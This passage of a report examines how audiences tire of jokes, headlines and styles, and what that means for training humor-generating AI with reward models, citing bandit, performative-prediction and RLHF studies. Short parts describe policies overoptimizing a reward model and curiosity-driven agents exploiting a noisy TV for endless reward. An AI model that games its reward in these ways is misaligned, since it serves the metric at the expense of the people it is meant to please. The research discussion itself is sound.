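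The effect of the unusual tricks didn't last. "Eventually the novelty wore off, and we had to go back and retest," said Amelia Showalter, the Obama campaign's director of digital analytics. Econsultancy's *Seven lessons Obama's digital team learned from A/B testing emails* adds that the campaign had to use the yellow highlighting sparingly for the same reason. The amount of retesting suggests that the staff took the problem seriously. On one day in October, the campaign sent messages to 166 groups of subscribers, and 84 of these were A/B tests, according to MediaPost's *Obama Campaign Email Efforts Marked By Continual Testing*.

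However, the staff described the fading in interviews and gave no figures for it. Some of it may have been an illusion, because the version that wins a test usually owes part of its lead to luck. If all 18 versions were equally good, the winner would still score about 1.8 standard errors above average, and it would lose that lead the next time. People who had responded to an early email might also have had less money left to give. To rule out these explanations, the campaign could have kept a random group of subscribers who never saw yellow highlighting, then sent a highlighted email to everyone. If the highlighting worked better on that group than on the others, the others had probably tired of it.

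The campaign found no harm from sending more emails, which seems odd if novelty wore off so quickly. Perhaps subscribers tired of particular styles but not of campaign emails in general, and 20 writers could keep supplying new styles. But MediaPost reports that the evidence of no harm was little more than the fact that donations kept coming in. That can happen even while some subscribers learn to ignore the emails, especially as an election approaches.

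### Clickbait headlines

The website Upworthy became famous for "curiosity gap" headlines, which hint at a surprise that readers must click to see. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for one story, and the site tested the most promising ones on its readers. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analyzed 12,448 of these tests, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015 and included 53,699 headlines.

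Upworthy's headlines got fewer clicks as the site got older. The coefficient for the site's age was −0.309, so when a story appeared one standard deviation later, a reader's odds of clicking on it were about 27% lower ($e^{-0.309} = 0.73$). By comparison, adding a negative word to a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the headlines worked best when the style was new to readers. Upworthy later said that the style lost its novelty and fell out of favor around 2014.

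The decline is well measured, but the tests don't show what caused it. Upworthy randomly assigned headlines within each test, but the comparison between 2013 and 2015 isn't randomized. Later stories may have been duller, or the first readers may have been enthusiasts who later left. Seasonal change is a weak explanation for a decline over more than two years. The effect of competition is hard to separate from wear-out because other sites copied the style, and readers could have tired of it there before visiting Upworthy.

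The collapse in Upworthy's traffic is weaker evidence. NPR's *Upworthy was one of the hottest sites ever* (2017) reports that its reach had fallen to about 20 million by November 2014, less than a quarter of its peak. But most of its traffic came from social media, and Facebook had begun promoting such stories less, according to Ingram's *Upworthy pivoted, and you'll never guess what happened next* (2015). *Clickbait Spoiling via Question Answering and Passage Retrieval* (2022) says Facebook changed its ranking twice to reduce clickbait. A drop in visitors wouldn't by itself lower the click rate in Upworthy's tests, which counts clicks per showing of a headline, though the change might have affected who visited.

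Falling attention to a song, a film or a meme is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a million people want to see a film, and each week 40% of those who haven't seen it buy a ticket. The film sells 400,000 tickets in the first week, 240,000 in the second and 144,000 in the third, even if later audiences enjoy it as much as the first. To find out whether people are tiring of something, researchers need to track the same people's responses over time, or at least compare newcomers with people who have already seen it.

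Although Upworthy's click rates fell, readers' preferences between headlines seem to have stayed much the same. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained a language model on tests from before October 2014 and used it to predict the results of later ones. Its predictions were correct for 86.5% of the 2,892 pairs with a clear winner, compared with 53.7% for the same model without this training. Robertson also said in PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests* that the effect of negative words was present throughout the period. A model trained this way, like a reward model fitted to pairs of jokes, could therefore keep predicting winners while the audience lost interest.

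Jung and An left out tests from June 2013 to January 2014 because the archive's creators had found a fault in how Upworthy assigned readers to headlines. Robertson and colleagues published before that correction. The fault probably affects comparisons within a test more than it affects a decline across the whole period.

Some formulas may have worn out faster than others. Jung and An found that headlines with question marks tended to lose to headlines without them, although the untrained model predicted that the question headlines would win. Readers may have grown used to question headlines, or such headlines may never have worked well. These results don't show which explanation is right.

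### Words that sound like AI

In early 2024, researchers pointed out that ChatGPT overused words such as "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked words like these in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv from 2018 to 2024. Several, including "delve", had become much more common after ChatGPT appeared, then began to decline around April 2024. The use of more ordinary words that ChatGPT also favors, such as "significant", kept increasing.

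Geng and Trotta think that authors began avoiding words that had become known as signs of AI. Christoph Leiter and colleagues had instead attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The decline started in April, which counts against this explanation. Geng and Trotta also had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, revise some abstracts, and it still added such words. Telling it to avoid four of them reduced their use but didn't eliminate it. Newer models could still have contributed to the later part of the decline.

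Vocabulary also changes for ordinary reasons. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found significant changes in the use of 13% of the words it studied, and some of those changes just reflected new research topics. But new topics wouldn't explain why the use of "delve" fell so soon after researchers drew attention to words like it.

Writers seem most likely to remove the words that stand out. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) looked at the full text of papers and found that "underscore" was the most common of the words it associated with language models. It suggests that "underscore" sounds more acceptable in academic writing, while authors are more likely to replace "delve". If so, training a model to avoid today's telltale words may just shift the overuse to words that readers haven't noticed yet.

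These studies measure what authors write, not how readers feel. An author might delete "delve" because it has become boring or because colleagues might suspect that a chatbot wrote the paper. The sudden drop fits the second explanation better, since habituation depends on how often people see a word, while public criticism can change its reputation within weeks. Repeated exposure may also contribute by teaching readers to recognize a style, which they may then dislike because they know where it comes from. Geng and Trotta cite a study finding that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good at recognizing AI text.

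An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same jokes but telling some that a person wrote them and others that an AI did. Each group would include people who had already read many jokes in the same style and people who hadn't. If readers dislike anything labeled as AI, the AI label should lower ratings even among people new to the style. If they are tired of the style, those who have read many such jokes should give lower ratings under either label.

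### Following the same audience

None of the studies described here tracks how funny the same people find one model's jokes over several weeks. Google's method would work well for this. Researchers could recruit volunteers and randomly assign half to read the model's jokes every day for eight weeks. Both groups would then rate the same set of new jokes by the model. If the regular readers found them less funny than the newcomers did, the difference would be the effect of the daily reading. Both groups could also rate new jokes by a human comedian, to show whether the regular readers had tired of the model's style or of jokes in general.

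The researchers would need to track dropouts. For measures such as clicks, Sadeghi and colleagues suggest counting absent users as zero, but nobody can tell how funny an absent reader would have found a joke. If the most bored readers left, the average rating among the rest could rise. Paying everyone to return for the final session, including those who had stopped reading, would reduce this problem.

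## How much an audience that tires can be given

Suppose a developer knew exactly how fast a chatbot's regular users tire of each kind of joke and how fast they recover. The developer could then plan which jokes to tell and when, but even a perfect plan could amuse those users only so much. Nobody has measured this limit for real audiences, but a small model with made-up numbers can show what it depends on.

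### A style that tires people and recovers

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, point out that recommendation systems usually treat preferences as fixed. They designed a bandit problem in which each option's reward falls with repeated use and recovers while the option goes unused. This report applies the problem to jokes and leaves out the random noise.

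A joke in a given style has value $b - Ls$, where $b$ is its value when the style is fresh, $s$ is the audience's satiation (how tired they are of the style), and $L$ is the value lost per unit of satiation. After each joke, satiation with a style becomes $g(s+1)$ if the joke was in that style and $gs$ if it wasn't, so $g$ is the share that carries over.

Let $g = 0.5$ and $L = 4$, and let style A have $b = 10$. If the policy uses A every time, the jokes are worth 10, 8, 7, 6.5 and so on, settling at 6. Now add style B, with $b = 8$. If the policy alternates, each style rests between uses, so A settles at 8.67 and B at 6.67, which average 7.67. But a scorer trained on first-exposure ratings rates A at 10 and B at 8, so it picks A every time, and the value settles at only 6.

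| Rule for choosing the next joke | Long-run average |
|---|---|
| Higher first-exposure rating (always A) | 6.00 |
| Whichever style pays more right now (A, A, B) | 7.62 |
| Strict alternation (A, B) | 7.67 |
| A, A, B, A, B, A, B | 7.68 |

The second rule is greedy, meaning that it takes the best joke available now and ignores the effect on later ones. It does slightly worse than it could because it sometimes uses A when resting A would make its next use better. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a greedy policy uses the favorite style through the second-to-last turn and another style on the last. Swapping those two turns gives a higher total because the favorite gets a rest before its final use.

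Simply taking satiation into account, without planning ahead, raises the result from 6 to 7.62, which is most of the improvement. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that with five options over 30 turns, planning up to 15 turns ahead did almost as well as computing the best full plan. Each of these shorter plans took less than 2 seconds to compute, while the full plan took 1,610 seconds.

All of these rules except the first require a developer to know something about how people tire. First ratings reveal only $b$. If people rate A 10, 8 and 7 on three consecutive uses, the losses compared with the first use are 0, 2 and 3. In this model, each loss is $g$ times the previous loss plus $gL$. The second use therefore gives $gL = 2$, and the third gives $2g + 2 = 3$, so $g = 0.5$ and $L = 4$. Estimating $g$ and $L$ from noisy reactions takes many more jokes, so Liu and colleagues' algorithm begins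 by using each option many times in a row, which itself bores people. For 1,000 jokes in five styles, that would mean about 20 in a row in each style.

### Why variety has a ceiling

Satiation with a style is a sum over its past uses, in which a use $d$ jokes ago counts for $g^d$. Any two jokes in the same style that are $d$ jokes apart therefore cost $Lg^d$ between them, so it pays to space them out. If the policy rotates through $n$ equally good styles, the average settles at

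$$b - L\,\frac{g^n}{1-g^n}$$

With $b = 10$, this is 6 for one style, 8.67 for two, 9.73 for four and 9.98 for eight. More styles bring the average closer to 10 but never past it, because variety only reduces the loss from tiring. An average above 10 requires jokes that are better when fresh.

Liu and colleagues prove that rotation is the best schedule when all the options are identical, and that the greedy rule produces it. A developer whose styles are about equally good could therefore rotate them without measuring $b$, $L$ or $g$. But real options differ in how much time people need between repeats. Liu and colleagues remark that people can enjoy tacos on consecutive days but need time to recover from a steakhouse. Similarly, people probably need longer to recover from a ten-minute shaggy-dog story than from a one-liner.

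The model also assumes that tiring of one style doesn't affect the others. Liu and colleagues suggest relaxing this, since someone sick of one restaurant's pizza will probably avoid other pizzerias too. One way to do so is to have each joke increase satiation with every other style by a fraction $c$ of what it adds to its own.

| Styles in rotation | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
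| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8.67 | 7.33 | 6 |
| 4 | 9.73 | 7.87 | 6 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The ceiling is now $10 - 4c$. At $c = 1$ people tire of jokes in general, and variety doesn't help. In the example with A and B, strict alternation does worse than always using A once $c$ exceeds 0.625, though an occasional B still helps until $c$ reaches 0.75. So the scorer that always picks A could be nearly right, depending on $c$, which can't be worked out from its ratings.

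The experiment with a long run of puns, described earlier, would give an estimate of $c$. For a chatbot, $c$ may be high even if the topics vary widely, because users could tire of a recognizable voice.

### When the novelty never returns

Some jokes, such as puns, may never regain their effect unless the listener forgets them. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) studies options whose reward falls with each use and doesn't recover with rest. Its motivating examples are advertisements and boring online tasks.

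In this case the greedy rule is optimal. Suppose successive jokes in style A are worth 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, halving each time, and those in style B are worth 8, 4, 2 and so on. The greedy rule picks jokes worth 10, 8, 5, 4, 2.5 and 2. No schedule of six jokes can have a higher total, because these are the six highest values available and the rule reaches them without skipping any jokes. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) uses the same rule as its benchmark when the rates of decline are known.

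The policy's total never exceeds 36, however long it continues, because A can contribute at most 20 and B at most 16. But a style's total can be unlimited even if the value of each new joke falls toward zero. If the $n$th joke in a style is worth $10/\sqrt{n}$, the hundredth is worth 1 and the ten-thousandth 0.1, yet the total keeps growing, reaching about 186 after 100 jokes and nearly 2,000 after 10,000.

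Averages over a style's whole history can hide its decline. In one of Levine and colleagues' simulations, which runs for 30,000 turns, one option gives a reward of 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 after that, while the other always gives 0.5. The first option's overall average would fall to 0.5 only after another 37,500 uses, so someone who compared lifetime averages would never switch during the simulation. Levine and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by averaging only recent rewards.

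The greedy rule can fail badly when some jokes lose value with time and others lose it with use. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) studies this combination. Suppose a comedian tells five jokes today and five tomorrow. Five puns are worth 10 each on either day, but each works only once. Five jokes about today's news are worth 9 each today and nothing tomorrow. A comedian who follows the greedy rule tells the puns today and has only worthless jokes left for tomorrow, for a total of 50. Telling the news jokes today and the puns tomorrow gives a total of 95.

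A steady supply of new styles can make up for the lack of recovery if each style fades very slowly. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (2022) considers an endless supply of options. If each use lowers an option's value by no more than about $1/T^{3/2}$, the total loss over $T$ turns grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, which is about the best possible even when options don't fade. Over 10,000 jokes, that limit is roughly one part in a million per use, far slower than any fading in the experiments with repeated jokes.

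### Reaction, rate and total

Whether there is a limit to how much a policy can amuse people depends on what we add up. In every row of the table, a single joke is worth at most 10.

| Audience | Long-run average per joke | Total over time |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers, four styles in rotation | 9.73 | No limit |
| Recovers, but half the satiation spreads, four styles | 7.87 | No limit |
| Never recovers, styles A and B halve with each use | 0 | 36 |
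| Never recovers, $n$th joke pays $10/\sqrt{n}$ | 0 | No limit |
| Never recovers, one new style like A for every four jokes | 4.69 | No limit |

In the last row, the policy uses each new style four times, with values of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, then drops it. The average would be higher if new styles came faster, rising to 7.5 with a new style for every two jokes and 10 with a new style for every joke.

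An unlimited total matters less in practice, because one person can read only so many jokes in a lifetime. Someone who reads 20 jokes a day for 60 years reads 438,000, so even at 10 points each, that person's total is about 4.4 million. More listeners would raise the combined total without making any of them laugh harder. Training could raise the average score forever only if individual reactions had no upper limit. The unbounded gains discussed earlier, in connection with the tails of a scorer's errors, also required this condition.

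Making each joke as funny as possible can also conflict with getting the most enjoyment from the whole conversation. Suppose there is only one style, with $L = 12$, and the policy may stay silent on some turns. The value of a joke told every turn settles at −2, which is worse than silence. A joke told every second turn is worth 6 points, or 3 per turn, and one told every third turn is worth 8.29, or 2.76 per turn. Joking every second turn therefore gives the most enjoyment per conversation, even though each joke would be funnier if they were spaced further apart.

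### Retraining as the audience changes

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining on newer data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the model causes the change. The paper calls a prediction performative if acting on it affects the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

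Suppose a policy picks a style at random for each joke, A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Once the audience's satiation settles, it averages $p$ for A and $1-p$ for B. The average reward for the next joke is then $10 - 4p$ in style A and $4 + 4p$ in style B.

| Share of A | A pays | B pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 75% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 62.5% | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.125 |
| 0% | 10 | 4 | 4 |

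If a developer starts with only A, the audience comes to prefer B, 8 to 6. Retraining on these ratings, with nothing to discourage large changes, gives a policy that uses only B. The audience then comes to prefer A, 10 to 4, so the developer switches back. If each version stays in use for a long time, the average rating is about 5, which is worse than the 6 from never retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining switches between two models forever.

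When the developer uses A 75% of the time, A and B get equal ratings, so the developer sees no reason to change the mix. Perdomo and colleagues call such a policy stable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) says its optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces." But using A 62.5% of the time is better, because it keeps A fresher. A developer who found this policy by luck would see A rated a full point higher than B, and might make the policy worse by using A more.

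Perdomo and colleagues define the two ideas with a loss $\ell$, which is low when a model does well, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

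*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) distinguishes stability from optimality. A model is stable if it does well in hindsight on the data it produced, which stay fixed while we compare it with other models. Judging optimality also requires the data another model would have produced, because the data change with the model. Ordinary ratings supply only data from the model that was used.

The best policy may even have to be inaccurate. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a forecast changes the probability that a coin lands heads. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of 75% makes that probability 75%. This forecast is stable, with an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% raises the probability to only 77%, but the error falls to 0.1833 because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

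Developers may still aim for stability because it is easier to find and check, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. A stable point is often a reasonable substitute for the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point near the best one when the loss is well behaved and the data depend only weakly on the model.

But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable policy can also be the worst one. Its example can be applied to a running gag. Let $\theta$ be how much of a show is devoted to the gag and $z$ how well the audience knows it, and suppose the gag adds $\theta z - \theta^2/2$ to the show. Audiences learn the gag in proportion to its use, so $z = 0.75\theta$. Given what the current audience knows, the best choice for the next season is $\theta = z$, which cuts the gag by a quarter. Repeating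 this every season shrinks the gag toward zero. Yet once the audience has caught up, the gag adds $0.25\theta^2$, so dropping it is the worst choice and using it as much as possible is the best. As Miller and colleagues recommend, a developer could avoid this by estimating how the audience will respond to a policy before choosing it.

The theory fits tiring audiences imperfectly, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when someone uses it. An audience with a memory violates this assumption until it has had time to settle. The best random policy in the example also averages only 7.125, while strict alternation averages 7.67, because random draws sometimes repeat a style twice in a row. A chatbot that writes each joke without knowing what it told the user yesterday has the same problem.

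### Does a learned pattern stop paying?

These limits come from assumptions about how people tire. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, proposes a deeper reason for them in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He suggests that something is interesting while the observer is learning to describe it more briefly, in the way a computer compresses a file. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to compress, and white noise, though unpredictable, is boring because there is no pattern to find.

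On this account, comedians combine familiar ideas through a connection the listener hadn't noticed, so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than its parts do separately. Once the listener has learned the connection, it is no longer rewarded. Nonsense earns no reward either, which is an advantage over the rewards for improbable text described earlier, since those couldn't reliably separate wit from nonsense.

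If a listener needs $C_t$ bits to describe a joke after hearing it $t$ times, the interest from each hearing is the number of bits saved. Over $T$ hearings, these savings add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(C_{t-1}-C_t) = C_0 - C_T$$

If a listener needs 100 bits to encode a joke at first and 60 after understanding it, the joke's total interest is 40 bits, whether understanding it takes one hearing or ten. Unless the listener forgets, no schedule of retellings can raise that total. An endless supply of jokes with new connections has no limit on its total interest, but a person can learn only so fast, which limits how quickly the jokes can provide interest.

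The theory explains puns better than some other pleasures. Chaplin's viewers still laughed at the same moments the second time, and a child's remark or someone else's fall can stay funny for weeks. Huron (2013), in *A Psychological Approach to Musical Form*, observes that music is more repetitive than almost anything else in human experience, and far more so than stories or cartoon strips. Listeners evidently get something from repetition in music besides learning the tune. Schmidhuber could reply that the theory deliberately leaves out these other kinds of pleasure, like the warmth of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss. In that case, the theory limits how interesting a joke can be, but not necessarily how much people enjoy it.

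Most of the evidence for the theory is anecdotal, including Schmidhuber's memory of grinning while learning to juggle. He suggests testing it directly by having people learn to predict sequences and report how rewarding it feels. Under the theory, the reward should be greatest when their predictions are improving fastest and vanish when they stop improving.

### Martindale's restless artists

The psychologist Colin Martindale argued that audiences' boredom drives the whole history of art. His *Aesthetic Evolution* (1986) starts from habituation and from Berlyne's idea that people like moderately stimulating things. People would lose interest if artists kept producing similar work, so each generation's art has to be more stimulating than the last. Paintings can't keep getting larger or music louder, so the increase eventually has to come from novelty, complexity and surprise. Martindale developed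 the argument in his 1990 book *The Clockwork Muse*.

According to Martindale, new audiences don't reset the process, because they arrive gradually. Nearly everyone who read French poetry on January 2, 1650 had also been reading it on January 1, and the few newcomers had to catch up. The more an audience is exposed to an art form, the faster it should change. Egyptian painting may have changed slowly because the Egyptians sealed much of it in tombs, where nobody could see it and tire of it.

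To test the theory, Martindale took about 3,000 words from each of 109 British poets born between 1490 and 1949. A computer measured features such as rare words, words with many associations, and variation in word and phrase length. An index combining these features rose steadily throughout, even in the neoclassical period, when poets said they wanted order and simplicity. Prose from a British yearbook showed no such rise between 1770 and 1970, so the trend doesn't seem to reflect a general change in English. Ratings of Italian paintings and of British, French and German musical themes also rose over time. Ratings of Italian music rose and then fell, perhaps because later composers were writing operas for a wider public.

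This is good evidence that art keeps changing in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence that boredom is the cause, because the index measures poems rather than readers' boredom. Poets competing to stand out from one another might produce the same trend. Even if Martindale is right, artists have to work harder and harder to add novelty just to keep the audience's pleasure from falling.

Martindale described "evolutionary traps", in which the last artists working in a style become less original as they push it further. A new style can restart the process. But Kozbelt (2021), in *The Aesthetic Legacy of Evolution*, reports that Martindale later decided novelty could not increase forever, because eventually the work no longer communicates anything to its audience. Martindale claimed that the high arts were already extinct. Kozbelt, who admires the theory, considers the possibility that popular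 art instead carries on much as before, relying on forms that people find natural. If so, the trend toward extinction may apply only where artists work mainly for other artists.

### Is humor anti-inductive?

Some people call humor "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern stops working once people know about it. In markets, for example, traders who discover that a stock always rises on Fridays will buy it on Thursdays until the pattern disappears. If audiences learn to expect every comic formula, there may be no fixed optimum for training to find.

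This is a good argument against a fixed joke or style, but not against a fixed rule for choosing among them. In the example with several equal styles, "use the style that has rested longest" stays optimal forever, even though its pick keeps changing. The same is true if the audience tries to guess what comes next. Suppose a listener tries to guess which of ten equally good endings a comedian will use for a story. The listener will soon guess right every time if the ending is always the same, but will be wrong 90% of the time if the comedian chooses at random, even if the listener knows the rule.

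A stronger version of the argument is that audiences also tire of the rule. After enough stories with a random ending, people may get bored with surprise endings. In the model, this corresponds to satiation that spreads, with $c$ near 1. Whether this happens depends on how people respond, and calling something "anti-inductive" doesn't establish it. Some patterns do last. The kinds of headline that beat others on Upworthy stayed much the same while readers clicked less overall. New audiences also keep arriving, such as the six-year-olds who hear their first knock-knock joke each year.

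### How many jokes are there?

If jokes wear out permanently, the supply matters. Ori Amir, a psychologist at Pomona College, tries to estimate it. Amir, in *Are AI-generated Jokes Truly Original?*, describes the core of a joke as two topics and an association that connects them. For one *New Yorker* cartoon showing a cross between a wolf and a car, the association might be "hybrid". With $N$ nouns to use as topics and 10 associations for each pair, the number of possible jokes is

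$$\frac{N^2}{2}\times 10$$

An adult knows about 14,000 nouns, which gives about 1 billion jokes. English has at least 80,000 nouns, which gives 32 billion. Someone who heard a new joke every minute for 16 hours a day would need more than 2,800 years to hear 1 billion.

The calculation assumes that ten associations is a fair average and that any two nouns can make a joke. Asked why an apple sat alone on a chair, for example, Amir answers, "Because Newton was late that day." Amir considers the estimate conservative because it leaves out celebrities and verbs, among other things, but admits that jokes about random pairs may be less funny than jokes about topics people care about.

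How long jokes can last an audience depends on how many are good. If one in a thousand of the billion is worth telling, there are a million, enough for ten a day for about 270 years. If one in a million is, there are 1,000, enough for 100 days at the same rate. Nobody has measured this fraction. The best jokes may also be the ones everybody finds first. In the contest for the wolf-car cartoon, for example, 17% of entrants made a joke about a hybrid.

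Amir also counts types of joke at the most abstract level, combining 12 ways of connecting two ideas with 3 basic kinds of opposition, such as normal and abnormal. That gives only 36 types, which may be enough. If people recovered so slowly that 99% of satiation carried over from one joke to the next, and $L$ were adjusted so that a single type used every time still settled at 6, rotating 36 types would average 9.9. If listeners never recovered, the total supply would matter instead of the number of types. In either case, satiation that spreads across types would do more damage than a shortage of types.

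### Audiences also learn

Experience makes new jokes possible, such as call-backs, and can make a familiar format easier to follow. These benefits are missing from all these arguments, in which experience only uses jokes up. Schmidhuber notes that listeners who have learned the principles of Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more, though they may have studied it because they already liked it. Kozbelt also cites a scholar who argues that the rules of this music aren't natural for people to process. Liu and colleagues list brand loyalty, which makes an option more rewarding with use, among the effects their model leaves out.

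The model can include learning by letting $b$ rise. Suppose a style's $b$ starts at 10 and moves a tenth of the way toward 13 each time the policy uses it, as the audience picks up more references. If the policy uses only this style, with $L = 4$ and $g = 0.5$ as before, the $k$th joke pays

$$9 - 3(0.9)^{k-1} + 4(0.5)^{k-1}$$

The reward falls from 10 to 7.28 by the fifth joke, then climbs back toward 9. Stewart Lee's sardine joke seemed to follow this pattern. One possible reason, under the model, is that people tire of the joke quickly while they are still learning to enjoy what Lee is doing with it. A developer who tested the style for five jokes would see only the decline and might drop it just before the reward began to rise.

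Learning can therefore raise the ceiling. If the policy rotates among several styles whose $b$ has risen to 13, the average approaches 13 instead of 10. Further learning could raise the ceiling again, but only up to the limit on a single reaction.

Learning can also make other jokes less rewarding. Someone who has read a thousand puns understands new ones faster but also recognizes the old tricks in them. Martindale expected art to change fastest when artists create mainly for one another, because that audience sees the most art and prefers more complex work. A chatbot's most devoted users might likewise understand the most references and be the first to find its usual jokes too simple.

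## Rewards that take account of what the audience has seen

The most common way to keep a reward up to date is to collect new ratings and retrain the reward model. Developers do this mainly to correct the model's mistakes, and it may not help when people get bored. Other methods change the reward itself by adding a bonus for novelty, taking the audience's history into account, or counting how people react months later. None of the studies described below followed people who read one model's jokes every day.

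### Retraining on fresh ratings

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this method. The researchers' reward models became less reliable at high scores, apparently because the models had learned from few high-scoring outputs. So the researchers trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its outputs, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They proposed repeating this cycle indefinitely.

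To check that the benefit didn't come only from more data, they trained two policies on about the same amount. One used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of outputs from early models. The other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: those early models, best-of-n, and the retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. But better outputs were harder to rank. The final reward model ranked about 74% of pairs from the early models correctly, and 67% of pairs from the retrained policies.

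In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this cycle with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Training each reward model on all the ratings so far and restarting the policy from the original model worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization.

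Fresh ratings can therefore correct an inaccurate reward model. But Wolf and colleagues' experiment can't show whether they help with an audience that has tired of a style, because a gold model's ratings don't change with repetition. For such an audience, keeping all the old ratings could even do harm. Suppose the share of people who prefer style A to style B falls from 80% to 60%, 40% and 20% over four equal rounds. The pooled ratings show a tie, although the current audience prefers B by four to one. Using only the latest round would correct this but discard three-quarters of the data. If the developer recorded how much each rater had already read, the reward model could learn from all four rounds.

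New raters' scores won't reflect any boredom with the model's style. But people who rate outputs for months may tire of that style sooner than users do, because they read much more of it. The reward model would then reflect more boredom with the style than users feel.

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons of outputs from several versions of the policy at once, because training makes each version's outputs less varied. With jokes, these comparisons could also record when a rater has tired of the style the newest version uses most, since the rater might then prefer an older version's joke. If both jokes came from the same version, the rater might be equally tired of both.

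### Bonuses for novelty

A developer can reward outputs that differ from earlier ones, without waiting for people to get bored. In *CAN*, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to pictures. They started from Martindale's theory that artists must keep making their work more stimulating, but only slightly, because people dislike too large an increase.

Their system has two networks. A discriminator learns from 75,753 paintings in 25 styles, such as Baroque and Cubism. A generator makes images and learns from the discriminator whether each one looks like art and how clearly it belongs to a known style. If $p_k$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to style $k$, and $K$ is the number of styles, the generator tries to minimize

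$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{K}\log p_k + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\log(1-p_k)\right]$$

This penalty is lowest, at 4.2, when the discriminator assigns equal probability to all 25 styles. If it assigns 99% probability to Baroque, the penalty is about 11.9. The generator therefore does best with images that look like art but fit no style.

In the first test, people rated these images 3.2 out of 5 on average and images from an ordinary generator 2.8, but the ordinary generator's images had a much lower resolution. When Elgammal and colleagues repeated the comparison at equal resolution, the scores were 3.30 and 3.23, so the penalty seems to have added little to people's enjoyment. People found the new system's images slightly more novel than the ordinary ones and slightly less surprising.

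The discriminator's collection of art could grow over time, but it was fixed in these experiments, so a generator that made the same unclassifiable picture every day would have kept its full reward. A developer could prevent this by adding the generator's own images to the collection as a new style.

*ExTra* (2026), a method for training language models on problems with checkable answers, does keep a growing memory. It stores the embeddings of a model's earlier answers to each prompt. The bonus for a new answer $y$ with embedding $z$ is

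$$\mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\;\big(1-\max_{z'}\cos(z,z')\big)$$

where $z'$ ranges over the stored embeddings and $\cos$ measures similarity. An exact repeat earns no bonus, and an answer whose closest match has a similarity of 0.7 earns 0.3. Rewards for diversity within a batch, described earlier, have no such memory.

For jokes, the developer would have to replace "correct" with "funny enough", which would bring back the scorer's mistakes. The memory should also contain what each user has read, which differs from everything the model wrote during training.

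Requiring correct answers is essential, because a policy can be novel just by being random. Researchers who train agents to explore virtual worlds call this the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) rewarded agents for encountering things they couldn't predict, including in a maze with a TV that changed channels at random. Even an agent with a perfect model of the maze can't predict the next channel, so it can keep earning rewards by watching the TV.

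The same problem can arise with text. Ten words drawn at random from a list of 10,000 have a surprisal of 92 nats, however many such strings the predictor has already seen. A policy rewarded only for unpredictability could therefore keep earning reward indefinitely by writing this kind of nonsense.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty that more data would reduce from irreducible randomness. One way to avoid rewarding randomness is to reward prediction errors only if they shrink over time, as in Schmidhuber's theory of what makes things interesting. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to his 1991 work.

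Another remedy is to have the agent predict features of what it currently sees instead of what comes next. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that this protects against a TV that switches among a few preset images, but an agent could still get stuck in front of one that showed endless new images. Jokes pose a further difficulty because something can be new and learnable without being funny, such as a list of unfamiliar capital cities.

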